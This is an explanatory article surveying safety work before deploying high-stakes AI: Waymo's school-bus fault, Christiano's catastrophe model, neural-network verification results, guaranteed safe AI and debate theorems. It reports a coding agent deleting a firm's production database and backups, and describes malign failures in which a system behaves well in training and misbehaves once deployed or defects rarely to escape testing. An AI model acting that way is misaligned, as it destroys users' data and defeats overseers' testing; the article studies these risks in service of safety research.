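# Safety work before deploying AI systems whose failure would be catastrophic

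## Why average-case testing is not enough when one failure is a catastrophe

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on many examples and release it once its average error rate is low enough. This is sensible for a spam filter, whose mistakes are small and reversible, but much less so for a system that could kill someone or escape its operators' control, because a system with an excellent average can still fail once in a way that nobody can undo. AI safety researchers have developed several methods for use before deploying such systems, including mathematical proofs, deliberate attacks on the system, changes to its training, and estimates of how often very rare failures will occur. None of these is enough alone, and how far they justify deployment together is an open question.

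By Waymo's own count, its driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about three such crashes instead of about 58. In an analysis published in June, Waymo (2026) reported nearly the same reduction, 94%, for the period to the end of March.

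In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The software had long contained features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could calculate that it was in the way and move off. All 3,067 vehicles with that release had the fault. No collision resulted, but in Austin, Texas, one car moved off while a student was crossing the street. If it had killed the student, Waymo's cars would still have had about 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

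Waymo wrote a fix, validated it successfully and had it in every affected car by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations came after that date, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established the causes, and the software may not be the only one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, NTSB, describes an incident on 12 January in which a car stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove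 on, an error that a test of the driving software alone could not have caught.

### Terms, and some arithmetic

Researchers use "catastrophe" here to mean an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once, whether that is a taxi killing a pedestrian or an AI system taking control away from humanity. A high-stakes setting is a use in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so worst-case behaviour matters more than average behaviour. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. Waymo's yielding features in effect underwent a distribution shift in August 2025, when they began to receive a new kind of prediction.

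A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that a proof or test is meant to establish. "Stay stopped while the school bus's red lights are flashing" is close to being one, but for many harms nobody can write one. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the research group Redwood Research, told Filan that researchers at some stage have to face tasks where only a fuzzy process involving human judgement can tell a good output from a bad one. A red team consists of people or programs that try to make a system fail, so that its developers learn of the failure before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts the idea from older safety-critical industries.

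A system can have a good record and still pose an unacceptable risk, because small risks add up over repeated use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), μ_t is the chance that a system avoids catastrophe in round t, given that it has avoided one so far. Its chance of getting through all T rounds is the product μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. If μ_t is 0.9999 in every round, a test of 1,000 rounds will show no catastrophe about nine times in ten. Over 10,000 rounds of real use, the chance of no catastrophe falls to 37%, and over 100,000 rounds to about one in 22,000. NHTSA reasoned similarly in October 2025, when it began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. It thought similar incidents had probably already happened, partly because the cars were covering some two million miles a week.

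### Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described a general version of the problem in 2016. A learner acts in a series of episodes, each of which yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the learner observed and did. During training, the developers can consult an oracle, who might be a quality-assurance analyst, to decide whether a whole transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge made-up transcripts as well as real ones, so the developers can start looking for catastrophes before the learner has acted in the world. They can't consult the oracle during a real episode, because an analyst wouldn't have time to review each action.

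Christiano scored a learner separately on two numbers: the probability that it produces a catastrophic transcript in real use, and the total reward it earns provided that it never does. Separate scores prevent good episodes from outweighing a disaster, as enough of them would in a single average. The aim is for the learner to match the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) among those that never make a catastrophic decision. In one version of the model, the learner first goes through a batch of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, which fits cases such as a simulated crash.

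The model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what the world does. No policy could do this if the oracle judged outcomes alone, because some possible world would bring disaster whatever the learner did. So Christiano had the oracle mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision on observations that were plausible and that it ought to have been able to handle. For example, the oracle would not mark a transcript as catastrophic because a falling tree crushed the learner's taxi at a red light.

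The oracle also has to be competent enough to recognize a catastrophic action. A human can do this for a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive. Christiano proposed using a team of humans and AI systems that together are more capable than the learner. The existence of such a team is an assumption of the model, and whether anyone can build one is a hard problem in itself.

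With a good oracle and unlimited use of it, the problem can be solved in theory. Before each episode, developers would run the learner in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data as a failure, and repeat until they found none. For a competent learner, this process ends. But the number of environments grows exponentially, so nobody can search them all. Practical methods have to use a less demanding search, as Christiano's own proposal for red teams did, and any failures that search misses stay in the system.

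### What learning from mistakes can guarantee

The obvious alternative is to deploy the system, watch it, and retrain it on whatever goes wrong. Good theory supports this in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Buhl and colleagues restate Christiano's 2021 definition of such a setting. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, k the delay before retraining catches up with new data, and T the total number of decisions. Given a perfect training objective, retraining can keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people intend, to the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. If ρ and k are both 1, the total loss is of the order of 100 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and of the order of 1,000 over a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision.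 Mathematicians can prove bounds like this when the quantity that training minimises is convex, or bowl-shaped. For neural networks, where it is not convex, Christiano argued only that something similar should hold.

In a high-stakes setting, the bound gives no useful assurance. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the whole value at stake, and a limit of ρk√T permits losing all of it many times over. The bound also grows with the delay k. Waymo noticed its problem by monitoring cars on the road, and 44 days passed between the first known event and the day the fix began to reach the fleet. At two million miles a week, that is more than 12 million miles. The process worked as intended, in that the company found and corrected a fault, but it could not guarantee that the first dozen errors would be harmless.

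Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal guarantees of this kind essentially try every possible behaviour, and so assume that every mistake is recoverable. A learner that discovers an action is fatal by taking it cannot recover. They study a learner that can instead ask a mentor questions while it is operating, and show that in general any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

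*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also contains a more hopeful result. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when nothing catastrophic is at stake, then a learner exists whose rate of questions and whose shortfall both approach zero over time. The shortfall is measured against the mentor, who may be imperfect, so the guarantee is only that the learner avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The remote assistant in the January incident was, in effect, a mentor who gave the wrong answer. Developers can consult Christiano's oracle, by contrast, only beforehand, so they have to anticipate the dangerous situations.

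Developers can sometimes lower the stakes of a failure instead of changing the system. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that works in a datacentre with no outside connection, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its environment reset. They argue that this is plausibly a low-stakes setting, assuming the security holds. A taxi on a public street can't be isolated in this way. Even a low-stakes setting doesn't remove all danger. Christiano noted that if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, their situation can get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

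### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it cannot handle a new situation. It may behave erratically, or in a way that serves an outside attacker who has found the weakness. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

A failure that is benign in this sense can still cause harm. The school-bus fault was benign, and so, it seems, was a coding agent's failure at the small software firm PocketOS in April 2026. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the firm's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. It appears to have made a bad guess while having far too much access, and customers lost reservations.

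Malign failures are harder to test for because testing may leave out the conditions that trigger them. Ziegler told Filan that such a failure could happen in two ways. A system might behave well throughout training and wait to misbehave until a large distribution shift makes it obvious that training is over. Or, if it cannot tell training from deployment, it might misbehave at random, so rarely that the failure probably won't appear in testing but will appear over the far larger number of uses in deployment. More ordinary testing does nothing to address the first possibility and little to address the second.

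Christiano concentrated on malign failures and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones in the worst case. That focus is reasonable for choosing a research problem but too narrow for deciding whether to deploy a system, because incompetence can also kill people. Christiano accepted that benign failures could be disastrous in high-stakes settings. The two kinds of failure can also be hard to separate. Suppose a system predicts what someone wants and then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is a failure of competence, but it leads the system to pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

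### The 2018 argument for combining methods

Christiano's 2018 essay reviewed three approaches to worst-case behaviour and judged each a partial solution. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training on them. The search will miss some failures. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, many that the developers never found will occur after deployment. Verification means proving that no input in some range leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are extremely hard for any model complex enough to be interesting, and developers must first decide what to prove. Transparency means looking inside a model to see how it produces its behaviour. Christiano hoped this would help especially with malign failures. He reasoned that a model can only be competent at things its training exercised, so the machinery behind a malign failure should already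 be running during training. But developers who keep removing the faults they can understand may end up with a model that has only faults they can't understand.

He thought the approaches could partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Transparency can give an adversary hints about where to search, and adversarial training provides a way to fix the problems that transparency reveals. Ideas from verification can widen the range of attacks an adversary may try, which makes failures easier to find.

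This was an early argument for combining methods. Christiano wrote as an outsider to all three fields, claimed no new proposals, and expected the methods to work much better with an overseer considerably smarter than the model being trained. He had found no convincing reason why the approaches must fail, but that is not evidence that they succeed. A critic could accept that each method removes some failures and still doubt that developers would ever know they had removed them all, which is mostly what they need to know when deciding whether to deploy. Buhl and colleagues similarly hope that several flawed arguments may together make a decent safety case, provided the arguments are independent.

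Each kind of safety work before deployment is meant to answer a different question. Formal verification checks whether a trained network meets a specification on every input in a stated set. Proofs about a training method show what it will produce if certain key assumptions hold, and experiments that deliberately break an assumption show what happens when it is false. In a pessimistic evaluation, testers ask how badly things could go if the system or an attacker had every plausible advantage. Red teams search for any input that causes a catastrophe. Developers then use adversarial training to try to stop the model from failing on the inputs found, though it may still fail on others. Tail-risk estimates concern the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Reviewers also check whether each claim in the safety argument is true, and whether it stays true for larger systems.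 A safety case brings the answers together for the people who must decide whether the system is safe enough to deploy.

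## Proving properties of a trained network

A formal verification problem consists of a trained network f, a set X of possible inputs, and a property P that the output should have. A program called a verifier must either prove that f(x) has property P for every x in X or find an x in X for which it does not. The result applies to one network with fixed weights, whereas theorems about debate and other training methods apply to whatever network the training would produce.

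One common problem is local robustness, where X is the set of all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and P is that the network labels every one of them correctly. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph 32 pixels square can move by up to two steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255, X contains up to 5 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can run the network on all of them, so the verifier has to reason about large groups of inputs at once.

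### How a verifier works

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two relus are enough to show the main techniques. Let

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x),

where x can be any number between −1 and 1, and let the property be that f(x) never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take. Here x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so relu(x + 1) does too, and relu(x) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, f(x), must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Because the upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, this neither proves the property nor shows a violation. The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together, since relu(x + 1) reaches 2 only when x is 1, and relu(x) is 0 only when x is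 0 or less.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each part depends on x. Since x + 1 is never negative here, relu(x + 1) is just x + 1, and the only kink left is in relu(x). The verifier encloses this kink between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never below any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and never above the line (x + 1)/2. Using the lower line with slope 0 shows only that f(x) is at most x + 1, which can be as high as 2, so the bound is no improvement. Using slope 1 shows that f(x) is at most x + 1 − x, which is 1, and this completes the proof. Because the choice of line affects the bound so much, good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically.

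In a large network, even well-chosen lines are often not enough, because the gaps between the lines and the true function add up over many relus. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and splits again wherever a bound is still too loose. In the example, it would split at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, relu(x) = 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. For x ≥ 0, relu(x) = x and f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. Both pieces are linear, so the verifier finds the true range, 0 to 1, and proves the property.

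Splitting can take a lot of computation because each relu whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such relus could need up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A verifier is practical only if it can discard most of these cases in large groups.

### What verifiers have proved

Researchers have tested verification tools on the 45 ACAS Xu networks for almost a decade. These small networks advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the situation and has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Guy Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017, to these networks. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP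 2026)*. In the 2026 competition, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and disproved the other 47 by finding counterexamples.

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips. It proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples, leaving about 6% of the problems unsolved. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

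| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Look up database records, choose video quality | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict flows in a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
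| Sort images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sort images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |

The image problems are harder than average because their proposers left out any that a basic method could solve. Even so, the table suggests that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The winner had no trouble with networks that had up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs, but it did have trouble with much smaller networks that had thousands of inputs.

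Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, are very hard to verify because they multiply internal quantities together in ways that are awkward to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two image-classifying transformers to the competition, and to make them easier to verify, it kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network of any kind in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model.

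The sentence classifiers come closer than the other sets to what a chatbot developer would want to prove. Some of the sentences are questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and others are requests for medical advice. For each of many sentences, researchers generated variants with the same meaning, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier tried to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the right class, and succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. Even these proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording of the question could fall outside the box.

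Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT finished fourth in the competition, yet the organisers recorded 94 of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a property holds, and even α,β-CROWN had one wrong result on that set. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved by a very narrow margin might fail when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check. Such proofs would address verifier mistakes, but not rounding unless they also covered how the hardware does arithmetic.

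### Proofs built on an understanding of the network

Branch and bound treats a network as a large formula and does not use knowledge of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have tried to use such knowledge to shorten proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

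One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but even a model that takes only four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 16.8 million possible inputs. If researchers know how the model finds the largest number, they can treat many inputs together and write a much shorter proof, though the bound it proves is usually lower. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation of how they work, and returns an accuracy that the model is certain to reach.

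If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but the bound is weaker, so the strength of the bound also measures how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues found that better understanding of a network did give shorter proofs and tighter bounds, but only for transformers with a single layer that contains only attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what the attention mechanism copies to the output. An explanation also always leaves small errors with no pattern to them, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, which will probably be a bigger problem in larger networks. The same assumption made the interval bounds loose in the example above. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the typical effect of the errors instead of proving a bound. *Evaluating Explanations*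 (2025) cites later work with the same method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The theorem is also insufficient for high-stakes uses because it concerns only average accuracy over a distribution of inputs. To rule out a catastrophe, researchers would have to apply the same method to a property that must hold on every input.

### What makes a property provable

Before a property can be proved, someone has to write it down mathematically. For the power-grid problems in the competition, engineers already have formulas for the limits on voltage, on the output of each generator and on the flow through each line. Properties that depend on meaning usually have no mathematical form. For example, the rule for what a car should do when it sees a school bus with flashing lights is simple, but nobody has a formula for the set X of camera images that show such a bus. *Science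 of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists this problem as one of the main limits of formal verification, along with the resources it requires on large systems.

Researchers therefore tend to prove the properties they can write down. According to the workshop report, work on robustness often considers small changes to pixels, while the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or someone tampering with the scene. One set of competition problems does deal with a physical change, the movement of an indoor robot's camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

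A property is also easier to prove if the network satisfies it with slack, or room to spare. In the small example, if a verifier uses only interval bounds and cuts the right-hand half of the range, from 0 to 1, into pieces of width w, its upper limit for f(x) on each piece is 1 + w. It therefore needs two pieces to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5, and 100 to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.01. It cannot prove that f(x) never exceeds 1, although this is true, however small the pieces are.

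Finally, developers can train the network to make the proof easier. In certified training, they penalise the network for loose bounds as well as wrong answers. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. One network labelled 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and for 66.0% of images the verifier proved that the network would still give the correct label after any change of up to two steps per colour value. When Kaulen trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to eight steps, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee may have to accept a much less useful network.

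Two networks can behave identically but differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive across the inputs being checked. The best two verification tools solved all 120 problems in the Relusplitter set, but others failed on many. So developers who want to prove properties of a network have a reason to choose how it computes its answers as well as what the answers are.

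In 2018, Christiano relied on slack and training to argue that verification might work despite the complexity of large models. If almost any network is close to one that satisfies the property, then making the property provable might add little to the cost of training. For example, a developer can guarantee that a controller never requests more than a certain pressure by capping its output. This works because the danger is a single number being too high, but a cap would not prevent an AI system from deceiving its operators.

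### Proof as a contest with a stronger adversary

Christiano also connected verification to red teaming, in which an adversary looks for an input that makes the system behave badly. The most direct way to prove that no such input exists is to check every input, but that proof would be exponentially long. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, which means ignoring some of the facts that limit a real adversary. In effect, the proof considers a stronger adversary who can also use attacks that are impossible in reality. If even this adversary fails, no real attack can succeed.

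In the worked example, a real adversary has to choose one value of x. Interval bounds correspond to an adversary who may choose x = 1 for the first relu and x = 0 for the second. That adversary reaches 2, which violates the property, but no real input can do this, so the result doesn't settle whether the property holds. Linear relaxation corresponds to an adversary who must use the same x throughout but may replace relu(x) with any value between the enclosing lines. With the best lines, that adversary can't get above 1, so the property is proved. A good relaxation gives the adversary enough freedom to make the proof short, but not enough to violate a property that holds for every real input.

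Christiano hoped this view might make verification useful even without a written specification. Developers with a judge that can recognise a catastrophic action, such as the oracle in his model of learning with catastrophes, could extend it to score fictitious attacks as well as real ones, then train an adversary to find the worst. If the adversary kept failing, this would be stronger evidence of safety than a failed search among real inputs. It wouldn't be a proof in the usual sense, because the adversary might have missed something, and nobody has shown in general how to extend a judge to situations that can't exist.

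He also suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer as the specification. Developers would then try to prove that a fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. They would need the slow model only for the proof, so it could require too much computation to run in deployment. But each check would require running the slow model, while most verification methods assume that checks are quick, and covering every situation in a complex environment could take far more checks than training did. The slow model would also have to classify strange inputs correctly, which is the original problem. Christiano didn't think any of his suggestions was satisfactory alone.

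### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious use of proof. A powerful AI system's outputs would have to pass through a checking system before they could affect the world. The checking system would have three parts. A world model would describe mathematically what would happen as a result of each output. A safety specification would define which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then check whether, according to the world model, the output meets the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later piece by one of the co-authors, summarises the proposal and answers its critics.

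Checking what the AI proposes to do avoids some of the difficulty of verifying large networks, because the verifier doesn't need to analyse how the AI arrived at the proposal. The verifier can also prove a bound on a probability, for instance that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1%. While the system runs, a monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverged.

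The competition includes a very small example of the same structure. In one set of problems, the verifier has to show that a network can keep a drone stable. The drone's physics comes from another small network, trained to imitate a drone moving in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems and proved 68 of the properties. The proofs are about the imitation drone, and whether they apply to an actual drone depends on how accurate the imitation is.

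#### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics object that no formal specification can capture what people mean by safety, and that a powerful system would exploit the difference between the two. Even a correct proof might then fail to show that the system is safe. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a valid, machine-checked proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The mathematician would probably notice, but the operator of a power station might not notice that a specification left out one way for the plant to fail.

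The co-author replies that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. It can list the states that a particular system must not enter, and it can be stricter than necessary. Sometimes the verifier can prove even less. If an advanced AI controls a plant and a simple, trusted controller stands by, the verifier only has to show that over the next couple of steps the plant will stay in a state from which the simple controller could make it safe. AI tools could also help people find gaps in a specification by generating surprising cases that it permits. Other safety methods also require a definition of safety, and outsiders can at least read and criticise a formal specification.

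These answers are good for a power grid or a supply chain but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant. The co-author largely accepts this, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable. The backup controller helps only if people can say which states are recoverable, which is easier for a chemical plant than for a conversation that has persuaded someone to do something dangerous. The co-author argues that many narrow applications, such as secure software and protected infrastructure, would still reduce the damage that a dangerous AI or its users could do. That may be right, but it supports making the surroundings safer, and developers would still need some other reason to deploy the assistant.

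#### What if the world model is wrong?

The other main objection is that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics the co-author answers, gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its onboard software, but this did not establish whether the landing would succeed, or even whether a faulty transistor would stop the software from running.

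The co-author agrees that every model is imperfect but says that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. It has to be a sound overapproximation, which means it allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but if that is true, it may be enough for the proof. Interval bounds work the same way, since a range that is too wide can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

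They disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the whole human body, which is far out of reach. The co-author replies that showing the virus can't get into human cells would be enough. One could do that by modeling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on a cell's surface, within a tiny patch of membrane. Being this cautious would mean wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies, since these have to enter cells too.

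This reply greatly reduces the problem, but we still need to know that the model has left nothing out. The proof holds only if the list of surface proteins is complete and there is no other way into a cell, which only biologists can establish, by experiment. A model that is too cautious about the dangers it includes can still omit one. The proposed monitor can catch a mistake in the model if the first sign is a small deviation and the system can still return to safety, but it is useless if the first sign is the catastrophe itself. Learning from mistakes is useless in a high-stakes setting for the same reason.

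The co-author also expects that AI will make building models and proofs much less work, and there is now some evidence for this in the case of proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs. He thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and specifying harm, and that AI able to do this may arrive too late to be useful. In the competition, people had done that work before any verifier started.

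## Proving properties of a training method, and testing what happens when its assumptions fail

Some researchers try to prove properties of the training method rather than the trained model, because verifiers can't yet handle leading language models and many harms have no written specification. Their theorems have the form "if these assumptions hold, a model trained in this way will behave well". Such a theorem can cover models of any size, including ones nobody has built yet, but it gives no assurance if a key assumption is false. Much of the work is finding out which assumptions are false and what goes wrong when they are.

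Researchers have proved theorems about debate, for example, then found a failure that the first theorem didn't cover and designed new protocols in response. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to check directly. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the critic, tries to refute it. A weaker judge, usually a person, decides which has won, and the developers use that decision as the reward in training. If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, training the prover to win should also train it to give true answers.

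*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The prover traces through the function step by step, and the critic disputes only the step that calls a library. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

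### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. To win, an honest debater (one that argues for the right answer and follows the rules) might have to search through every possible solution, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proved a theorem that doesn't need this assumption.

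Suppose written instructions would settle a yes-or-no question in T steps. Some steps are ordinary computation, and others require a human judgement about a passage of length l, for instance whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The prover claims that the instructions lead to "yes" and writes out all T steps. The critic challenges one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step and the parts of the transcript it depends on, and consults a person if the step requires human judgement.

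The theorem gives the cost of this debate, where O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of":

- the honest debater computes for O(T log T) steps;
- the judge computes for O(l log T) steps;
- the judge asks for O(1) human judgements, a number that does not grow with T;
- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The proof is short. If the right answer is "yes", the prover can write out the true steps, and each will pass. If the right answer is "no", any list of steps that ends in "yes" must contain at least one wrong step, and the critic can find it by carrying out the instructions itself. When T is a million, T log T is about 20 million, but the judge still checks only one step. The result also covers cases where the prover must produce the solution, such as a draft contract, if people could in principle check it by reading a long written argument.

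People often disagree, so a second version of the theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. The prover might state that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a particular study. If the critic objects, the judge polls people, and the prover wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. This version also assumes that if the probabilities of individual judgements all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. An average of many opinions meets this condition with a small K, but whether the number of people who agree is odd or even does not, because a single changed opinion reverses the answer. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which developers can raise by repeating the debate, and the judge needs O(K²) human judgements.

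A fixed number of judgements can still be large. If a single judgement settles the whole question, K is about 1, and the constants in the published protocol would require the judge to collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. Much smaller constants would probably work, and the version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with the proof-checking program Lean uses different ones. Still, the theorem describes how the judge's effort grows and doesn't establish that the effort would be feasible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures the judge's effort by the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect, and its bounds suggest that this number can stay small even for complex tasks.

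### Which assumptions can researchers test?

The theorem replaces the question of whether a trained model will answer truthfully with several other questions, some of them much easier to investigate.

| What the argument for debate assumes | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|
| A right answer has a written argument whose steps people could check one at a time | Partly. They can try to write such arguments for sample questions, but a failed attempt doesn't show that none exists |
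| The debaters can predict how people would judge each step | Yes, by comparing predictions with real judgements |
| People judge single steps correctly | Only for steps whose truth they can establish in some other way |
| Small errors in judgements change the result only slightly | Partly, by altering some judgements and working out the answer again |
| Training finds the winning strategy | Partly, by training models on questions with known answers |

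Testing the assumption about people is expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. This may give misleading results, because the two kinds of judge can respond differently to debate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A debate protocol that fails with an AI judge might work with people, and researchers can't assume that a success would carry over either.

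The guarantee also has to hold after deployment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate without a human while the model is in use, and to trust the prover's answer unless the critic points out a flaw. This works only if the critic stays as good on new inputs as it was in training. Buhl and colleagues' safety-case sketch needs additional assumptions to address this.

Even if every assumption holds, the proof shows only that the answer is right, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules while disclosing information through the transcript that the developers didn't want disclosed.

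### A long argument with one hidden error

Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out its whole argument. In the programming example, it would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. In recursive debate, the prover instead breaks its claim into subclaims, the critic disputes one, and the prover breaks that one down further, until the judge can check what is left. The debaters therefore expand only one branch of an argument that might be far too large to write out. The 2018 theorem covers this kind of debate, but only because a critic with unlimited computing power can always work out which subclaim is false.

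In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics questions in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

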